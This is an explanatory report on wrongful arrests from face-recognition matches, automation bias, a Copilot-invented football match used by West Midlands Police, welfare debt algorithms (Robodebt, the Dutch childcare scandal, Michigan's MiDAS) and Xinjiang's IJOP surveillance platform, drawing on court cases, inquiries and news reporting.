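In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning, an officer used his phone to take two photographs of a computer screen playing the security footage. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, circulated pictures to nearby agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and emailed the result, which O'Connell's notes describe as "a 93% match on facial features" to a man named Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon's lawyers believe the pictures O'Connell circulated were the officer's photographs of the screen.

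O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had only passed the exit on the highway. He also said that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

The restaurant manager had already told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lives 300 miles away. O'Connell also asked for a search of number plate cameras, which found no record of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days. The suspect had apparently ordered by phone or online, so McDonald's may have held his payment details or phone number, but the complaint alleges that police never asked for them.

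In January 2024 an officer showed six photographs to the manager, but nobody showed any to the girl. The manager had been busy on the night of the incident and had not seen or heard everything that passed between the man and the girl. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

The number plate search was weak evidence, since cameras miss cars and people can travel in someone else's. But if the cameras had a 75% chance of catching one of Dillon's vehicles had he driven there, finding nothing would cut a 45% chance of guilt to 17%. The manager's choice would then raise it to only 21%, on the figures used above.

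O'Connell applied for a warrant in July 2024, after more than six months with no recorded work on the case. His application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, it left out the plate search, the phone call, the scar, the distance and the fact that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail, and the state attorney dropped the case within weeks, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026).

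The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff told ABC News that they could not comment. Dillon originally sued the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office too, but the July version of the complaint does not name it as a defendant. That office defended its training. It said that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that liability lay solely with any officer who made an arrest based on one.

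Pinellas has a point, because Jacksonville Beach's written policy called the results "strictly investigative leads". But the ACLU objects in its complaint that the policy did not explain what an officer had to do to confirm a lead. An officer could read the policy, hold a line-up and sincerely believe he had followed it.

How much blame O'Connell deserves depends on what he knew. He may have been negligent if he thought the line-up was real confirmation, but he was reckless if he knew how weak the case was and went ahead anyway. The complaint goes further and calls the gaps in the application "consistent with knowing omission or reckless disregard for the truth". It also blames his department for failing to train him and describes his conduct as the predictable result.

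### Angela Lipps and the Kentucky ruling

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud and said they had used face recognition to link her to the suspect. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota and that her bank records place her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She was in jail for about six months, until December.

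Prosecutors dismissed the charges. The police department first denied doing anything wrong, then changed its position in March 2026. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Dave Zibolski, the police chief at the time, admitted errors in the investigation. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. One of her lawyers says the city has never stated that she had no part in the fraud.

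Lipps sued Fargo and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. Her claims include malicious prosecution and violation of her civil rights. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports her allegation that police treated the search result as probable cause without corroborating evidence. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that the city had asked the federal court to dismiss the case.

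A federal judge in Kentucky had refused a similar request a month earlier. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, quotes Judge S. Chad Meredith as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

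Kilmer denies wrongdoing. To overcome qualified immunity, a rule that protects US officials from many lawsuits over their work, a plaintiff must show a violation of clearly established law. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not done so. Meredith held that qualified immunity did not protect Kilmer at this stage. He also saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

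The judge has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the court generally assumes the plaintiff's version is true and decides whether it would support a legal claim. Another federal court could also disagree, because a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

The ruling also does not define corroboration. Jacksonville Beach police had a witness who said she was completely sure, so a rule against uncorroborated matches would not necessarily have protected Dillon or anyone else whom a witness picked out after a false match. Detroit and Indiana have closed this gap by forbidding arrests based only on a face search and a line-up.

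### How many wrongful arrests are known

In a July 2026 complaint, the ACLU put the number of publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States at 15. Yu and Wessler had earlier counted Kimberlee Williams's arrest as the fourteenth in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Police arrested Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, on a warrant from Maryland.

Even the known total may already be higher. The complaint's review of earlier and later cases does not mention Osorio or a man named Killinger, who is suing police in Reno, Nevada. According to Killinger's own complaint, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer who arrested him has testified that the arrest should never have happened and that there was no corroboration. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*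 (September 2026) described a 38-year-old man, under the name "Nick", whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had wrongly arrested.

Cases also take a long time to come out. Police arrested Williams in June 2021, but the public did not hear about it until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's August 2021 arrest in St. Louis became public in January 2025. Defendants who never learn that police used face recognition cannot complain about it, and those who do learn may still be unable to contest it. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug deal, said the software had picked the wrong man, but according to the ACLU complaint, he did not get enough information before trial to challenge it.

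The fifteen cases are therefore a minimum, and they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody has published the total number of searches. At least 196 agencies had access to the Florida system alone in 2022. The cases are much better evidence of how wrongful arrests happen than of their frequency.

Several of them lived far from the crimes they were accused of. Lipps, Williams and Randal Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a Louisiana warrant, all say they had never visited the state that wanted them, and Dillon lived at the other end of Florida. A detective who works from local tips will mostly suspect people who could have been there, but a search of millions of photographs doesn't exclude people who couldn't, so somebody has to check afterwards.

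### Automation bias

Police use face search in conditions that strongly encourage automation bias. An officer has good reasons to trust the search, since it covers more photographs than any person could look through and may well have found the right person before. Checking a lead properly can take days. If the lead is wrong, the arrested person is harmed immediately, while the officer may hear nothing until a lawyer writes years later.

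Automation bias can stop people from looking for evidence, as when nobody asked McDonald's who had placed the order. It can also lead them to dismiss evidence they already have. According to Dillon, O'Connell checked the number plates, but the result made no difference. By then he had a suspect and could explain away anything that did not fit, for example by supposing that the man had borrowed a car or was lying about never having been there.

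The error becomes harder to see as it passes from one person to the next. The sergeant who ran Dillon's search could see the quality of the picture and any other candidates on the list. The complaint alleges that he told O'Connell about neither, and that O'Connell did not ask. The judge, who saw even less, read in the application that the witness had chosen "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which sounds as if two people had identified him independently. A doubtful resemblance in a photograph of a screen now looked like a solid case, and each person who handled it could assume that someone else had checked it.

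Automation bias is still a guess about what an officer was thinking. The same records would fit an officer who believed the software, one who did not understand line-ups, or one who just wanted to close the case. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need experiments in which they know the right answer and can vary the software's output.

### The English test recordings

Human review does not necessarily solve the problem, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether it did. In 2014 the BBC exposed organised cheating at British centres that offered an English test for visa applicants, where stand-ins took the spoken part for other people. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, used voice recognition software to look for the same voice under different candidates' names. Two staff members then listened to the matches, and ETS classed a test as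 invalid if both agreed.

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, investigated in 2019 and found that ETS had classed 97% of roughly 58,000 tests as suspicious (58% as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable"). These percentages are all shares of all the tests, so the 58% is not the share of software flags that reviewers upheld. The 97% is not the share that the software flagged either, because a test could be classed as questionable just because the candidate took it at a centre with many invalid results.

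Even 58% is a startling figure, but the listeners could have reached it without deferring to the software. The auditors accepted that cheating had been widespread, and at a centre where stand-ins took most of the tests, careful listeners should uphold most of the matches. But people who are given only recordings that a computer has already matched will expect to hear the same voice. ETS could have measured this effect by mixing in pairs of similar voices that it knew belonged to different people, without telling the listeners which pairs these were.

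The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, acted against thousands of people based on these classifications. The head of the audit office concluded that the ministry should have worked as hard to protect people who had not cheated as it did to remove those who had.

### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police made a simpler mistake before a football match between the Birmingham club Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025. The force recommended that no Maccabi supporters should attend, and the local Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the safety of public events, agreed. As part of the evidence of past trouble, police cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had made it up, and anyone could have caught the error by checking a list of football results.

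The chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied to a parliamentary committee that his force had used AI, first in December and again on 6 January 2026, when he told MPs, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" for previous matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. He later wrote to the committee that the error had come from Copilot, that he had only recently found out, and that he had not meant to mislead Parliament.

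He may well not have known. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer who advises public bodies on AI, said that AI has "crept under the radar" through search engines and browser plug-ins. A police force can therefore deploy AI without anyone in charge deciding to. But if an officer really had searched the football intelligence systems first, finding no such match should have been enough to make the force suspicious.

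Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, saw the main problem as confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) reports Cooke's preliminary finding that this bias had influenced the recommendation. The force had also exaggerated the behaviour of Maccabi fans at an earlier match in Amsterdam, and had been slow to talk to Birmingham's Jewish community.

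In Dillon's case, the police became suspicious because of the software's output and then found reasons to stay suspicious. In Birmingham, on Cooke's account, the police already had a view of the Maccabi fans, and the match Copilot made up happened to fit it. People tend to check a claim more carefully when it surprises them than when it suits them. The police might have rejected the made-up match on first reading if it had described the fans behaving perfectly.

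The invented match probably did not cause the ban by itself. Cooke found that the decision rested on spoken briefings on 7 and 16 October, which were "not materially inaccurate" apart from one discrepancy. The errors were in a letter and a report the force supplied on 10 and 24 October. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, gives the written material more weight. IOPC (2026) describes an allegation that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the decision and gave an unbalanced picture of the risk the fans posed compared with the risks they faced.

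The force apologised and stressed that Cooke had found no deliberate distortion or discrimination. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who has since left the post. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Guildford may have failed to make sure anyone checked the document properly. These allegations are unproven, and the investigation may end without disciplinary proceedings.

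## How welfare algorithms turned errors into debts

Benefit agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan largely automated the decision to demand repayment, so a mismatch between two records could become a debt without anyone examining the case. Dutch officials did look at parents' files, but they applied a rule so strict that a small gap in the paperwork could cost a family a whole year of childcare benefit.

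### From a mismatch to a debt

Events followed a similar course in all three places. An agency compares what a claimant has told it with other records, such as tax data, and finds a difference. This data matching is a reasonable way to choose which files to review, as a risk score can be. The trouble starts when the agency treats the difference as proof that it overpaid the claimant, though there are other possible explanations. It then tells the claimant to prove otherwise, often with documents that are several years old. If the claimant fails or does not reply, the agency takes the money from later benefits, wages or tax refunds. The claimant can appeal, but may hear of the debt too late, no longer have the documents, or win a ruling that changes nothing for anyone else.

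Making claimants disprove a debt matters most when people do not reply. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people whose records do not match, and it overpaid 200 of them. Six in ten of both the overpaid and the others do not reply. Of those 600 people, 120 were overpaid and 480 were not. If the agency has to prove its debts, it must investigate all 600. If claimants have to disprove them, the agency can bill all 600, and 480 of the debts will be false. The agency may also take the lack of complaints as a sign that the system works.

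Automation then spreads the error. A case officer who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes only in their own files, and a colleague may notice that similar cases are being decided differently. Software makes the same mistake in every file, so there is no inconsistency to notice. Even when one claimant wins an appeal, the software still applies the faulty rule to the next.

### The arithmetic of Robodebt

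The Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, obtained people's yearly earnings from the tax office. Its system spread these earnings evenly across the fortnights of the year, or of the employment period the employer had given, and compared the result with the income each person had reported.

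Robodebt used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. It still holds lessons for AI because the later steps, from the letter to the seized tax refund, would work the same way if a learned model had flagged the person. The error was also far easier to see than one inside such a model would be, yet the government took more than four years to stop.

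Australian law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and then claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

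Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, though the real rules were more complicated. Based on the averaged figures, she should have received 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 less in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a false debt of A$5,525.

In the example, the employer gave the tax office the right total, and the woman gave Centrelink the right income. But a man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefit all year and reported no income would have the same A$26,000 in his tax record, and under the same rule he would owe A$11,050. The mismatch was a good reason to investigate, but the department could not distinguish these two cases from the yearly total alone. It needed payslips or a call to the employer to establish whether there was a debt.

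Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, but very few recipients had a steady income. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the later public inquiry and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients with earnings, only about 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and under 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. Many people also claimed for only part of a year. About 500,000 people started receiving Newstart during 2015–16 and 325,000 stopped. Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case against the government, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, which is almost exactly the situation in the table.

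### Why the savings depended on silence

The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances. Compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and, where necessary, use legal powers to get information from employers. According to the official inquiry's findings, excerpted by the lobby group Self Employed Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, recipients were instead given a total income figure and had to go online to explain it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If they did not explain it, or the system did not accept their explanation, the system averaged the income and raised a debt, potentially with a 10% penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department was asking people for old payslips and bank statements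 that it had the power to obtain itself.

In a 2015 pilot, 60% of the people contacted had not responded by July, and the department had raised debts against them from the matched tax data. The plan was to review about 867,000 cases over three years. At the pilot's rate, roughly 520,000 would end in a debt based on averaging, which the inquiry later called probably inaccurate.

The scheme could not have run as planned with manual checks. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, so 867,000 cases would have taken almost 29 years. The department's forecast of A$1.2 billion in savings assumed that the system would automatically average the income of everyone who failed to respond. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) cites a Senate committee's finding that interventions rose from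 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 the following year. At one point the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as its interventions in all of 2015–16.

Recovery was mostly automatic too. The department deducted money from current benefits, hired debt collectors and told the tax office to hand over refunds. It could also seek an order stopping a debtor from leaving the country.

The most recent official totals come from Beach's 2026 Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, and has since repaid that money and cancelled the outstanding debts. Some of these people had been overpaid, and the settlement has a separate category for those whose recalculated debt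 was at least as large as the sum taken from them. But the government had no lawful basis for claiming any debt from income averaging alone.

### What officials knew about Robodebt

A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for benefit policy and law. In November 2014 one of its managers, David Mason, wrote that the proposal was flawed because averaging "does not accord with legislation", as quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The ministry's lawyers also warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, was advised in a briefing paper that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop the plan further.

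The warning then disappeared from the documents. On 27 February, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew this was untrue and had the wording changed to make the same plan look different. A Cabinet committee approved the version it received in March, which did not mention averaging and stated that the new approach would "not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

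Some of Withnell's colleagues seem to have sincerely believed the plan was legal. Officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when a full investigation had failed to establish someone's fortnightly income. Two of the scheme's designers reasoned that averaging was also a last resort when a person ignored a letter, because the department had no better information, but they overlooked that officers used to investigate first. The Commission found widespread ignorance of the relevant law in their branch, and found that subordinates were afraid to contradict a senior manager. It thought the manager's demands had most likely worn Withnell down so much that he chose a quieter life over integrity.

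Officials had a second chance in early 2017, after newspapers had published many complaints and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, had opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that in the second response she knowingly gave the misleading impression that the advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it continued for another two and a half years.

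Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled five times in 2017 that averaging had not established a debt, according to Pro Bono Australia. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. The department could therefore accept a loss in one case and keep using the same method in thousands of others. In 2018 a private law firm also cast doubt on the scheme's legality, according to Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine*. The scheme ended only after Amato's lawsuit and a September 2019 opinion from the government's Solicitor-General.

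### What the Robodebt inquiries found and what the court settled

After a change of government, Australia set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. It reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). The commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the agency should generally not collect a debt while the recipient disputes it.

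Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Commission first declined to investigate, but its inspector found the decision flawed because the Commission's head had a conflict of interest, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. A deputy commissioner then took over the case. In March 2026 the Commission published its findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by deliberately misleading others, and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

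The two inquiries disagree on some points. Holmes concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. The anti-corruption investigator found that he had misled the other ministry but was not satisfied that he had intended to mislead Cabinet, because by then his colleagues might have persuaded him that no new law was needed. Holmes also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal warning had disappeared, a finding Morrison has rejected. The later investigation held that he was entitled to rely on his officials' advice. These conclusions about Morrison conflict less than they appear to, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

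Neither Withnell nor Wilson has a criminal conviction over Robodebt. The Commission makes findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Commission had also compelled both to give evidence that prosecutors could not use against them. Without that evidence, it considered the case against each too weak to refer for prosecution.

In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a settlement between the government and the scheme's victims. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation, on top of A$112 million from a 2021 settlement. Most people whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or try to prove a larger loss. If a Robodebt materially contributed to someone's death, close relatives can claim for a psychiatric illness. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation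 payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should begin before the end of 2026.

The new money covers a claim that the victims had not made in 2021, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, they would have had to show that:

- a public officer did something that was beyond the officer's legal powers, while purporting to carry out public duties;
- the officer knew that it was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was;
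- the officer intended the harm, knew that it was likely, or was recklessly indifferent to the risk;
- the act caused the victims' loss.

The claim named the positions of five senior officials. No court has decided whether any of them committed misfeasance, because the government settled before a trial. Beach only had to decide whether the settlement was fair and reasonable. He relied partly on the Royal Commission's report, which he described as hearsay and opinion that he could use for that purpose. His language was still unusually harsh. He called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", listed "ministerial incompetence" among the subjects of the judgment, and wrote that the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 on, when the problems had become apparent. The government has, however, admitted that the debts were illegal.

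Whiteford argues that Robodebt was worse than a policy mistake because the government intended its central features and kept them after it had reason to know they were unlawful. The argument is persuasive for the later years. Some of the designers look merely negligent in 2015, but anyone who knew by 2017 that many of the debts were false, and kept collecting them to save money, had accepted harm to innocent people as a means to that end. A trial would have had to establish which individuals knew the debts were false, since someone could know that the scheme had a legal problem without knowing that the people it billed owed nothing.

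The most useful change to Robodebt would have been to require evidence of actual fortnightly income before raising a debt. This would have prevented nearly all the unlawful debts, because they were unlawful for lack of that evidence. A better appeals process would have helped less, since most people in the pilot did not answer the first letter.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and works out the final amount after the year ends. A family could easily receive more than €10,000 a year, and would have paid it to a nursery or childminder long before the office asked for it back.

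From 2013 the office used a risk classification model trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. It used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020. The office did need to know whether a foreign parent was living in the country legally, because the right to benefit depended on it, but many people without Dutch citizenship live there legally. The regulator also found that the office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The regulator's findings did not depend on anyone having intended to harm foreigners. A model that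 treats foreign citizenship as a sign of risk will send more foreign parents for checks whatever its developers intended.

Families could also come under suspicion without being flagged by the model, because fraud teams investigated childminding agencies and everyone who used them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office for its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families who had used a single agency. The office had stopped their benefits before asking for evidence.

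The outcome then depended on a rule separate from the software. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the office treated them as entitled to no benefit. Suppose childcare cost €16,000, the benefit covered €15,000, and the parents could prove they had paid only €800 of their €1,000 share. If the office had reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing €200, it would have reclaimed about €190. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full €15,000, about 80 times as much. Officials could also label parents as deliberately or grossly at fault and refuse them an affordable payment plan, so a missing receipt could leave a family in debt for years.

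Australian tribunals ruled against income averaging, but the department kept using it. In the Netherlands, the courts sided with the officials. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent with a small gap in the paperwork could still owe the full amount after a final appeal. The court then decided that the law had allowed proportionate recovery all along.

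In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted improperly towards the parents who had used that agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until years later. Palmen eventually became the junior minister in charge of redress and signed the Dutch finance ministry's February 2026 progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

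A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, officials, the administrative courts and parliament itself, which had demanded tough action on fraud and passed the law. The government resigned the following month. It promised €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, with more for those who could show greater losses. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 officials had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims.

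The Dutch government is still compensating parents and aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reported in February that the ministry had completed the last full assessments of parents' cases. Ministerie van Financiën's *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) says that many parents are still claiming for additional losses and that officials have begun to offer settlement agreements to speed this up. In July 2026, members of parliament were asking about a new ruling from the Council of State and press reports that some people may have received too much. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that questions about both were justified.

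Removing citizenship from the model would have made the checks less discriminatory, but it would mostly have changed which families officials checked. Those families would still have faced ruin over a small error. Reclaiming money in proportion to the error would have prevented more of the harm. Parents whose benefits the office stopped before looking at their evidence also needed officials who did not assume that all of a suspect agency's customers were cheats.

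### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. This was a more serious accusation than Robodebt made, because fraud requires an intention to deceive. A mismatch between two records is very weak evidence of that intention. Claimants who later sued in federal court alleged that MiDAS spread earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did over a year, and sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked. MiDAS could find people guilty of fraud if they did not reply in time.

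Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found an error rate of 93%. That rate applies to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, so it should not be applied to all 50,000 cases. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

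The state auditor found that appeals had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many of them missed the deadline to appeal. Meanwhile, the agency seized wages and tax refunds, and the right to appeal was of little use to anyone who first learned of the accusation that way.

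Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the seizures, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024), the state had by then acknowledged that nobody double-checked the computer's conclusions and that automatically adding large penalties had made things worse.

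A human check might have caught many of these errors, though a hurried reviewer could have approved the software's findings as readily as some detectives accept a face match. A safer rule would have required evidence of intent for any finding of fraud and barred penalties based only on an unanswered questionnaire. The agency could still have used MiDAS to find claims to investigate, and it could have recovered genuine overpayments without accusing anyone of fraud.

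## How states use AI for deliberate repression

Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all eventually compensated people whom their benefit agencies had wronged. In Xinjiang, people whom police detain after a computer alert have no right to a lawyer and no effective way to seek redress. Police there can act on almost any alert because they face so few consequences for mistakes.

### The Xinjiang platform, step by step

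The police data platform in Xinjiang is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced in 2016 that it had won a contract to build the platform, which would gather information about people's everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. In early 2018 the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers use to communicate with the platform. It had a security company reverse-engineer the app and published the findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch never saw the central system, but leaked bulletins and lists of detainees show much of what happens after an alert.

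1. The platform gathers data on everyone in the region. Its sources include street cameras, some with face recognition, as well as checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters. Some checkpoints secretly collect the identifying numbers of passing phones. Officials also visit homes and record details such as height, blood type and the colour of the family car. The platform links all this to each person's identity card number.
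2. It looks for anything that its rules treat as abnormal. Most of the rules seem to be simple conditions. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, for example, the platform raises an alert.
3. It sends an order, which the app calls an "investigative mission", to an officer's phone. The order identifies the person and gives the reason for suspicion, such as a phone that the system has lost track of.
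4. The officer questions the person or their relatives and fills in a form. For unusual electricity use, the officer can choose from explanations such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation". Some missions also require a search of the person's phone. The officer then reports whether the person seems suspicious.
5. Officials decide what to do with the person. The platform attaches labels, or tags, to people, and someone with several tags faces harsher treatment. The options range from surveillance to "education and training" in a camp or criminal detention.

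This process can be much faster at a checkpoint. When the platform matches someone to its lists, officers can receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

The app marks 36 types of people for special attention, including those who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", stopped using a smartphone or seldom use their front door. It also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), an internal notice from the regional Communist Party committee, lists 4,122 people whose only stated offence was opening and closing an account at least three times with the same identity card.

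Experts disagree about how much AI the platform uses. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined the leaked bulletins for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), described it as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement with AI. Human Rights Watch thought it might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed. The code that outsiders have seen supports Human Rights Watch's view. Some cameras use AI to recognise faces, but many of the rules that single people out are as simple as Robodebt's averaging.

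### From alert to detention

*Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports what happened to 24,412 people the platform flagged in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
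| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officers checked and cleared. Even if officers cleared all 419 people it does not account for, fewer than one in fifty would have been cleared. Some of its local figures do not add up, so the totals may be slightly wrong, but small corrections would not change the overall finding. It lists as problems that some of the people flagged had moved away or died and that students and public officials were "difficult to handle", and it calls for local officials to try harder.

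A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that about 10% were detained for "terrorism" or "extremism", and that the authorities did not accuse any of these people of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because they were related to someone, such as a person who had shared forbidden content. The platform flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called it.

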